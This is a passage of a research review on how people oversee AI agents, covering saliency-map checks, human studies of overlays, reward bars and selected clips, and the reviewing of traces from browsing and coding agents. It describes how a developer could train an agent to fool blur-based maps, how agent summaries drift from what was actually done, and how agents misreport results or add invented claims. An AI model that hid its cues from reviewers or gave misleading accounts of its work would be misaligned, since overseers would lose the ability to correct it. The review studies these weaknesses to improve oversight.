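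Plain gradient maps passed both checks, but guided backpropagation, which produces crisp and convincing pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input fell in between. The bird was still recognizable after several layers had become random, because multiplying by the input copies its shapes into the result. But the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the randomization began. Many displays show only the size of each value, which hides this change. Using different colors for positive and negative values would show it.

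Huber and colleagues applied the first check to Atari agents. Greydanus and colleagues' formula depended surprisingly little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Counting only the chosen action's score, instead of all the scores, solved most of the problem. That change is probably worth making in any blur overlay.

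Researchers still use these checks on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a recent type of image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced meaningless speckles would pass as long as the speckles changed when the network did.

### Maps that someone has altered

People can also change a map without changing the network's outputs. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that manipulated maps deliberately. For a gradient-times-input map, a simple shift in the input can be enough. Suppose a network doubles its input, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. The gradient is 2, and the map shows 2 × 3 = 6. A second network that receives the same input plus 10, doubles it and subtracts 20 gives the same output as the first on every scene. Here its output is 2 × 13 − 20 = 6, but its map shows 2 × 13 = 26.

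Blur maps have a different weakness. Blurred patches never appear in the game, so a developer could train an agent to react to them in any way without affecting how it plays. The overlay could then look innocent even if the agent relies on a forbidden cue. A reviewer with reason to distrust the developer should instead change the scene in ways that also occur in normal use. Training the agent to mask its reliance on a cue under those changes would also alter its behavior in normal use.

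### Following attention through training

Recent work more often compares maps with behavior. Beylier and colleagues trained agents with four common learning algorithms and added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks. They repeated this on the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the totals had to come from the network.

In Breakout, saliency for all four kinds of agent soon shifted from the bricks and the displayed score toward the ball and paddle, before their play improved much. By the end, DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Despite this difference, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar game scores.

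The researchers then changed the color of the bricks. They measured the effect as

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they lost nearly all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recoloring the displayed score and a wall, which covers a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. This test is close to the procedure above, including the control change, and here the maps correctly identified the fragile agents.

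A further experiment suggests that one cause is the store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. Shrinking this store reduced the agents' saliency on the bricks and helped DQN cope with the new color. QR-DQN improved less, so the store is probably not the whole explanation.

In another test, agents played Pong with an extra ball that had no effect on their reward. Their maps still showed some saliency on the extra ball, and they sometimes went out of their way to hit it. A reviewer watching only the score wouldn't notice this.

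The method requires someone to label the objects in advance, and its totals can't easily represent relations such as the distance between two cars. The researchers also left out frames in which objects overlap, which keeps the totals clean but excludes some of the moments of contact that a safety reviewer would most want to examine.

### Robots that follow instructions

Robot policies built on vision-language models are much larger than Atari agents, and testing every patch of every camera image would be slow. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur many random patches at once, repeat this 100 times, and record how much the robot's predicted movement changes each time. A patch's brightness on the saliency map is the average squared change over the runs in which it was blurred. Each map takes 5.18 seconds to make, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal prediction,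 so the method suits review after the fact better than live monitoring.

They then calculated how much of the brightest area lay on irrelevant background. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share correlated with the robot's success rate at −0.77, so more reliance on the background went with more failures. This is promising, but the researchers tried five cutoffs for "brightest" and highlight the one with the strongest result. The robot also hadn't trained on 23 of the tasks, and unfamiliar tasks could lead to both more failures and more reliance on the background, without one causing the other.

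Zhang and colleagues also compared their maps with attention maps, which take almost no extra computation to get from these models. When they altered the background, changes in the robot's movements correlated with changes in their maps at 0.64 to 0.78 and with changes in the attention maps at 0.49 to 0.64. The comparison somewhat favors their method because it builds its maps from changes in movement. They warn that the method can fail when several movements would be equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, an average over both may hide what each choice depends on.

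Attention maps can look right while the robot ignores part of its task. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) studied two widely used models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. In OpenVLA, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time. In a task that involved turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. A reviewer who saw this overlay would reasonably assume that the robot was following the instruction.

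The researchers then named a different object in the instruction. In some cases this made a large difference, but in others the robot behaved much as before. It seems to have learned which movements go with which scene, and reviewers can't tell from the attention map whether it did that or understood the words.

Hiding parts of the image revealed more. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average. Hiding the target lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 48 points, but hiding the robot's body lowered it by 69, so OpenVLA relied more on the robot being visible than on the object it was supposed to pick up. The 96% figure doesn't show this because it counts attention to the robot as a hit.

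Developers have also begun to use saliency during training. *ActGaze* (2026) hides parts of the image to find out which regions affect a robot's actions, then uses the result to teach the robot where to look, which improved performance. A sensible-looking gaze map from such a robot is partly a product of this training, so a reviewer should still move the objects and see what the robot does.

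## What human studies of overlays and selected clips found

A saliency map can pass these checks and still be useless to the person looking at it. Researchers have tested saliency maps, charts of the rewards an agent expects, and clips of selected moments with people judging game-playing agents. The maps helped less than one might hope. The charts and clips helped more, though partly because the questions people were asked suited them.

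### Spotting an agent that cheats

The hint-pixel experiment produced the most encouraging result for overlays. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that relied on the hint pixels and one that relied on the game itself. The students answered multiple-choice questions after watching both videos, then answered again after watching the same videos with overlays.

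| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| The one that used the game | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The one that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who picked the sound agent rose from 11 to 18. But everyone saw the plain videos first, and nobody watched them twice without the overlay. Some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look, or because hearing the same question again suggested that their first answer was wrong.

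This probably doesn't explain the whole change. Before seeing the overlay, 21 students said the cheating agent relied mainly on the ball; with the overlay, 21 said it relied mainly on the hint pixels. Students who switched generally wrote that they saw the first agent attend mostly to "the green dots". Still, 13 of the 31 students chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell, even though the overlay highlighted a cue that never moved.

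### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people. Everyone watched a clip of Pac-Man that stopped just before an important turn. Half then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw object maps of those frames instead. Both groups then tried to predict the turn.

The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. The paper takes this as a sign that both kinds of picture are valuable, since the maps left out the walls and didn't show what the objects were. However, both groups had just watched the clip, which showed both. The scores may be similar because most people relied on the clip.

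Results differed a lot between the ten scenes. People predicted significantly better with screenshots in one scene and with maps in two. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left toward a cherry or keep going down toward ordinary pellets. With screenshots, 75% of people predicted that it would go for the cherry, but with maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down. The maps seem to have helped here because the agent's priorities differed from a person's, and a reviewer can't easily tell in advance when that will happen.

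People also found the maps hard to read. In a separate task, they watched a five-second clip twice, looked at three maps, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so more training might have helped.

Overlays do little better with image classifiers, where a reviewer has only one picture and one answer to understand. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 new images. For each image, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's answers, and half of them also saw saliency maps of the examples. Those who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the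 time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = .045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but this hardly helped them predict its answers on new images.

### Overlays, reward bars or both

Reward decomposition splits Q, the agent's estimate of future reward, by type of reward. In state s, the value of action a is the sum of its values for each type c:

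Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all c

Suppose attacking a large enemy fort is worth +120 for destroying the fort and −50 for expected harm to allies, a total of 70. Attacking a small fort is worth +80 and −5, a total of 75. The agent attacks the small fort, and a bar chart of the four numbers shows that the large fort scored lower only because of the expected harm to allies.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared these reward bars with saliency maps. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had studied AI. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack one of the objects around it. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward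 bars, or both.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also gave small bonuses for subtler points and deducted a little for errors.

People with both displays scored significantly higher than people with neither (p = .005). *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, gives statistics that imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. Neither display alone raised scores significantly compared with having no display.

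To separate the effects of the two displays, the researchers compared everyone who had reward bars with everyone who didn't (p = .012), then did the same for saliency maps (p = .086). About half of the people with maps also had reward bars, so the second comparison doesn't test maps alone. If the groups were equal in size, the bars raised scores by about 0.46 standard deviations and the maps by about 0.31. The experiment is too small to show that the bars work better than the maps.

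The displays may have helped people notice different things:

| What people noticed about the agent | How many noticed | How many of them had the display |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximize its score | 46 | 36 had reward bars |
| It considers future rounds | 13 | 9 had reward bars |
| It expects penalties it shouldn't expect | 8 | 8 had reward bars |
| It acts differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had saliency maps |

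About half of all participants had each display, so 9 out of 13 or 10 out of 15 could easily be luck. The researchers also picked these four observations from a list of 18 because they showed interesting differences between groups. Eight out of eight is harder to explain by luck.

Those eight people had found a real fault. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its allies. Its training method counted these accidents when it estimated future reward, so the agent learned to predict heavy penalties for harming allies. After training, it no longer acted at random and seemed to attack an ally only when it had no other target, but it still predicted those penalties, even for many attacks on enemies.

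The reward bars showed these penalties directly. The saliency maps couldn't, because they showed how strongly an object affected the agent's expectations but not whether it raised or lowered them. Even so, only about one in eight people with reward bars mentioned the fault.

People with reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who had only maps. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the worst at predicting what the agent would attack, and the group with neither was the best. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people call up explanations when they need them.

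How the researchers introduced the maps may have mattered too. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". People who hear that are likely to think a map records where the agent looked.

In all of these game experiments, participants could see nearly everything on the screen that mattered to the agent's choice, even without the overlay. None of them was missing a crucial fact about the agent's input, unlike a reviewer who never learns that the folder was labeled "duplicates". The modest results for overlays are therefore no reason to think that showing reviewers the agent's input would help only modestly.

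### After-action review

The routine in the tank experiment resembles an after-action review, a kind of debriefing that the US Army uses after training exercises. The people involved go over what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why the two differed, and what to do about it. A reviewer could apply it to an agent like this:

1. Stop the replay just before a decision. Write down what a sound agent should do and what this agent will probably do.
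2. Play the decision and compare it with both answers.
3. Use the displays to look for the reason for any difference.
4. Write down the suspected fault and another situation in which it should show up.
5. Repeat this for the next decision, then describe the agent's general method at the end.

At one decision in the tank game, for example, an enemy tank was threatening an allied city. Most people expected the agent to attack that tank, but it attacked something else. Anderson and colleagues count 19 people as having predicted this correctly, 13 of whom had seen reward bars at earlier decisions. None of the six reward types concerned enemy tanks, so a reviewer might suspect that the agent ignores enemy tanks whenever it has another enemy to attack. The agent's choice at a later decision with an enemy tank supports this.

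Writing the prediction down first guards against hindsight, because almost any choice can look reasonable once a reviewer has seen the action and a plausible overlay. The routine also produces specific claims about the agent that the reviewer can check with counterfactual tests.

The tank experiment can't show that the routine finds more faults than casual watching, because all four groups made predictions and then saw the outcome. Their predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions. Participants answered two questions at each decision about any misbehavior they had seen, but the evidence about the agent's misplaced fear of harming allies comes from their descriptions at the end, which is a good reason to keep the routine's last step.

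### Choosing which moments to show

Fourteen decisions filled most of a two-hour session, and a real run may contain thousands. Someone has to choose which ones people see. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, looks for moments when the agent's choice makes a big difference to its expected reward:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

A moment's importance is the difference between the values of its best and worst actions, so it is 8 if three actions are worth 10, 9 and 2, and 1 if they are worth 10, 10 and 9. The method makes a short clip around each of the most important moments. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, leaves out moments that closely resemble ones it has already chosen.

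*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the first two tests, with 40 and 48 people. Participants watched summaries of two Pac-Man agents and tried to pick the better player. They were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips or clips from the start of play.

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates of reward, so it can miss moments that matter for safety. The Ms. Pac-Man agents in the previous section had no penalty for being caught by a ghost. Such an agent may expect about the same reward whether or not it is caught, so HIGHLIGHTS could skip the moments a reviewer most needs to see. A reviewer should therefore add some clips chosen in another way, such as moments just before a collision or an error message.

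#### Important clips with and without overlays

Huber and colleagues then tested clips and overlays together on 133 people recruited online. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One played for the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat ghosts), and one had an extra penalty for being caught. Each summary had five short clips, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for their importance. Half the participants saw the clips with saliency overlays.

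For these agents, the researchers measured a moment's importance as the gap in value between the best action and the second best. They did not use the lowest value because it meant little, since several of the game's nine joystick actions do the same thing and the agents had neglected some of them. However, if the two best actions both move Pac-Man left and are equally good, the new formula gives the moment a score of zero even if every other direction is fatal.

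Participants selected up to three objects as most important to each agent's strategy. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, and they received a bonus if they chose the better player.

| Clips | Overlay | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
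| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips clearly mattered more than the overlay. Important clips significantly improved both the choice of objects and the choice of the better agent when there was no overlay, but only the choice of objects when there was one. Adding an overlay made no significant difference to either result; the smallest p-value was .062, for choosing the better agent from typical clips.

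On typical clips, the overlay may have made people worse at picking objects. The paper tested only whether overlays helped, and its p-value of .965 implies that a test for harm would have given roughly .035. Nobody had predicted this harm, so another experiment is needed to test for it. The harm could have arisen because the overlays mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, while the scoring depended largely on what each agent had earned rewards for, so people who picked objects because they were highlighted could lose points.

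The overlays looked somewhat more useful when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. For important clips, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with overlays and 1.50 without (p = .088). The improvement came mainly from people noticing that the agents used information close to Pac-Man. The choice of clips had more effect on whether people identified an agent's goal.

Most people didn't mention the overlay when they explained their answers, and some complained that it was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot tests, an agent's highlights were spread widely because it hadn't yet learned what was important, but some people thought the agent was good because they took the spread to mean that it was considering more information. The 19 participants with AI training seemed to benefit more from the overlays, but there were only four or five in each group.

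#### Important clips with reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the overlays with reward bars and tested 127 people on a highway driving game and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent favored, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it favored neither.

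Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars. The combination did best on two of the harder questions, although its lead on the second was tiny:

| Moments | Reward bars | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 18% correct | 12% correct |
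| Important | No | 26% correct | 30% correct |
| Typical | Yes | 44% correct | 20% correct |
| Important | Yes | 55% correct | 31% correct |

With three possible answers, guessing would give 33%, so even the best group did no better than chance on the question about ghosts.

The reward bars are hard to compare with the other displays for two reasons. First, people with reward bars saw still pictures while the others saw videos, so some of the difference may come from having a still picture to study or from not seeing movement. Second, the question suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to rank the agent's rewards, and the bars showed how much of each reward it expected. In Pac-Man, the researchers had also used the same kind of numbers, along with the agents' actions, to decide which answers were correct.

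Reward bars also require an agent that estimates each type of reward separately. A reviewer can't simply add them to a finished agent that has only one estimate for each action, whereas many kinds of saliency map need no retraining.

#### Contrasting clips for judging an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how people decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. The study had 280 participants and an agent that collected colored balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then replaced the agent's policy with the ready-made alternative that best matched their corrections. Participants knew that the new policy could be better or worse.

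One group only read that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and accepted or rejected the update. They watched the policies play on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

An answer counted as correct if the participant chose the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. People who saw the contrasting board did best overall. The difference was largest for harmful updates, where they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. Seeing the agent improve on a familiar board evidently made people too optimistic about how it would do on others.

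That familiar board was better for judging how well the agent performed on it. When an update improved performance on that board, 89.8% of people who saw the board judged the update correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the contrasting board. People who saw the familiar board also felt better informed about how their corrections had changed the agent. Both groups were about equally satisfied overall (4.98 and 4.90 out of 7), so asking reviewers which display they liked would not have revealed which one helped them catch bad updates.

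The result is useful, but the method for choosing the board depends on knowing how well both policies did on it, which the researchers could calculate from an exact scoring rule. Anyone who can calculate this for real tasks can compare the policies' average scores without asking a reviewer. A practical tool would have to look for differences in behavior instead, and many of those may be harmless.

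The most striking contrast can also make the better policy look worse. Suppose a new policy scores one point higher on 17 boards and ten points lower on the last. Its average is 7/18, or about 0.4, points higher, but the contrasting clip shows only the failure. That may still be the right clip for a safety reviewer to watch, provided the display also shows how typical it is.

The significance tests treat each decision as independent, although the same person could make several, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small. Ofra Amir, who helped develop HIGHLIGHTS, co-authored all three of these clip studies. Tests by other groups would strengthen the case for selected clips.

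### Did anyone measure intent?

The studies asked people for quite different things:

| Study | Prediction | Understanding | Trust | Finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | – | What information the agent used | – | Which agent was less robust |
| Iyer and colleagues | Next turn | Which maps matched a clip | – | – |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Classifier's output | Features it was sensitive to | – | – |
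| Anderson and colleagues | Next target | How the agent decided | – | Faults in people's descriptions |
| Huber and colleagues | – | Strategy and important objects | Which agent should play for them | – |
| Septon and colleagues | – | The agent's priorities | – | – |
| Solomon and colleagues | – | The agent's skill | Whether the agent should play for them | Which updates did harm |

The studies by Huber and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues came closest to measuring judgments of intent, since participants had to work out what an agent was trying to get. But the short list of possible goals contained only harmless ones, such as eating pills or driving fast. None of the studies tested whether people could tell a bad aim from an honest mistake, and none included an agent with a reason to hide what it was doing.

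Reward bars are an ambiguous guide to that harder question, because a tall bar can mean either that the agent values that reward highly or just that it expects to get a lot of it. In Pac-Man, an agent trained with equal weights on all rewards went mainly for normal pills because the maze is full of them, even though they are worth the least individually. An agent that deletes files might likewise show a tall bar for "free disk space" because it finds so many duplicates to delete, even if it places a high value on keeping the one file that has no copy.

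## Reviewing the runs of computer-use and software agents

Participants in the game studies watched short videos, sometimes with a chart or an overlay. But people who give a task to a computer-use or coding agent often leave while it works and come back to a long text record, much of it written by the agent.

### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. It shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Traces of coding agents usually include tool calls (requests to the surrounding software, such as a request to read a file) and their results.

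| Part of the trace | Where it comes from | Does it show received input? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before acting | No |
| Descriptions of actions, stated reasons | The agent | No, only the agent's account of it |
| Tool calls | The surrounding software | No, they show what the agent did |
| Tool results | The surrounding software | Yes, if nothing shortened them on the way to the agent |
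| Screenshots | The surrounding software | Only if the agent received the same images |
| Summaries, final answer | The agent | No, only the agent's account of it |

Even genuine screenshots can mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) prepared Magentic-UI's runs for review. They retook screenshots by hand when the system had captured a page before it loaded, or when the agent had cited text below the visible part of the page. An agent's stated reasons may also have been written after the run. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator doesn't show its reasons by default, so in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked it to explain each step after the task was over.

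Many reviewers read little besides the final summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the tool calls from 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summaries alone recovered about a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so reviewers can't identify the sessions that need correction by how much the summary leaves out.

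The one-in-eleven figure understates how much the summaries cover. The average session had about 65 actions and the average summary about four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as mentioning a single edit.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the actual run. A reviewer who compares the plan with the summary may therefore find that they agree in the very runs where the log would have shown a difference. Their comparison uses broad categories such as "read" and "write", so it can't show that any particular summary was false. They also tried to check individual claims automatically, but their checker accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder had rejected, and they drew no conclusions from its results.

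### Three studies of one browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI and could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
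| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. Each counted failure is one by the person and the agent together, so the counts don't measure what share of an agent's errors people miss.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log entry was the agent's own account, and the participant would have found the error by checking the cart.

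The errors in the aquarium task were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

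#### Three ways to summarize a run

In the second study, people saw finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. They always had the full trace and one of three summaries. The Flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes. The Citation design explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each checked or unchecked. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

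| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The Flowchart probably encourages this, because a sensible sequence of steps still looks sensible when one step used the wrong filter.

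The Specification's lead may not be due entirely to its design. Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. People also spent over two minutes longer with the Specification and consulted the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation design), so they may have caught more errors because they checked more.

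#### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each entry linked to highlighted text and screenshots, and a symbol marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Its cutoffs are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one.

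| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface but didn't catch more of them. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They made two more correct judgments with the new interface, both by accepting right answers, whereas two people had rejected right answers with the ordinary trace.

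The change in confidence is the most troubling result. With the ordinary trace, people felt much surer when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases (4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones), so feeling unsure was no longer a useful sign that an answer needed a second look.

The check marks may be the cause. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check. The check looked like independent confirmation but only repeated the agent's claim. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people who check an agent's programming work, distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough and confident people feel) from effective oversight (whether they find and fix the defect). Judging by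 the averages, Microsoft's interface raised perceived oversight but not effective oversight.

These results are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the −0.65 estimate is about −1.5 to 0.1, and the interval for the 0.85 estimate is 0.01 to 1.9. Both calculations treat judgments as independent even when the same person made several. The accuracy result also does not rule out a real benefit, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

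### Looking things up

A better layout helps people find things. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about two runs of a research agent, one shown in the AgentGUI viewer and the other in the agent's standard dashboard. People took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Without one very low score, the dashboard's accuracy would be about 84%.

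The quiz questions covered details like how long each part of the run took and which files the agent produced, and people could tell from the quiz where to look. This was a fair test of whether people could find information, but they didn't have to decide whether the agent had done anything wrong. In the Microsoft studies, people sometimes accepted a wrong answer even with the relevant evidence on the screen.

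### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Tang and colleagues tested supervision under harder conditions, using 16 websites they built with one dark pattern each, a design that steers users into doing something they didn't intend. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting the video continue counted as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement.

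The paper says that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of 16 tasks. Its own table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Operator also deserves part of the credit. In earlier tests without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings were similar, the supervisor's judgment mattered mainly in those five:

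| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems to be required | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from about 11 people, but the first two improvements are large. Supervisors often stopped a run without having identified the trick, because the agent did something they didn't expect, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

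Participants paid less attention to the rest of the page when they worked with the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time with the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but their comments are consistent with it. One person said of the products the agent hadn't clicked, "I did not even see other ones." Someone who looks only at the chosen product can't tell whether it was a good choice.

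The display showed the agent's text beside its browser. Eight people described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Stated reasons could have helped somewhat with that. In the tests without a supervisor, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 noted that a box for sharing information was already checked, and gave this as a reason to leave it checked. A reviewer could conclude from this note that the agent had noticed the box. It would take a further test, such as adding an instruction to share as little as possible, to tell whether the agent misunderstood what the user would want or put finishing the task first.

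### How developers review agents' work

Outside the laboratory, few people watch this closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work together with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it live. They mostly assigned small tasks that agents finished quickly, which may be why. In reviewing the results, they relied on four shortcuts:

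- They took the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output, the stated reasons and the summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The coding-session data give some reason to distrust the first of these, because a summary that drifts toward the plan will seem to confirm the plan. The second depends on the tests, which the agent often also writes. The last is the hardest to defend, because the developer has no independent way to notice a mistake.

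The developers used these shortcuts selectively. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to divide limited time, but we can't tell from the interviews how many errors the developers missed by using the shortcuts.

Developers also found repeated reviews burdensome. After asking an agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists aids for human oversight, including showing each completed unit of work as one set of changes. For repeated reviews, the display could show only what has changed since the reviewer last looked.

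### What a final reply cannot reveal

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses automated judges to demonstrate a stricter limit of judging by results. In a simulated support desk, a correct run verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run, such as removing the eligibility check before a refund. In 200 of them, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run.

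A small language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success until one checks how often it flagged the same runs without the fault:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Δ was zero for all four types. The model flagged certain replies whether or not anything had gone wrong. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

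Human reviewers would also score zero, because even an expert can't distinguish two runs from identical replies. The perfect score may not hold for human reviewers, since these runs had only about six steps and people skim.

It may not hold even for automated judges when the errors are more natural. Mohammadi also let a model operate the support desk, and a rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge that saw every step caught 6 of the 13, and the judge that saw only the reply caught 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the judge that saw every step flagged 4. Stopping early usually changes the reply, so the reply provides some evidence of this fault.

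The judge model's instructions also mattered. When it was given every step but asked only whether the reply was acceptable, Δ on the 200 faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The Microsoft studies likewise asked people only whether the answer was correct. Asking people whether each step was justified might help, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A reviewer can also check every step and still miss a false statement in the reply. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented statement to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had canceled a subscription. The judge that checked every step caught only 9 of these. Reviewers should probably compare the reply with the log as a separate task.

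### Finding the input behind an action

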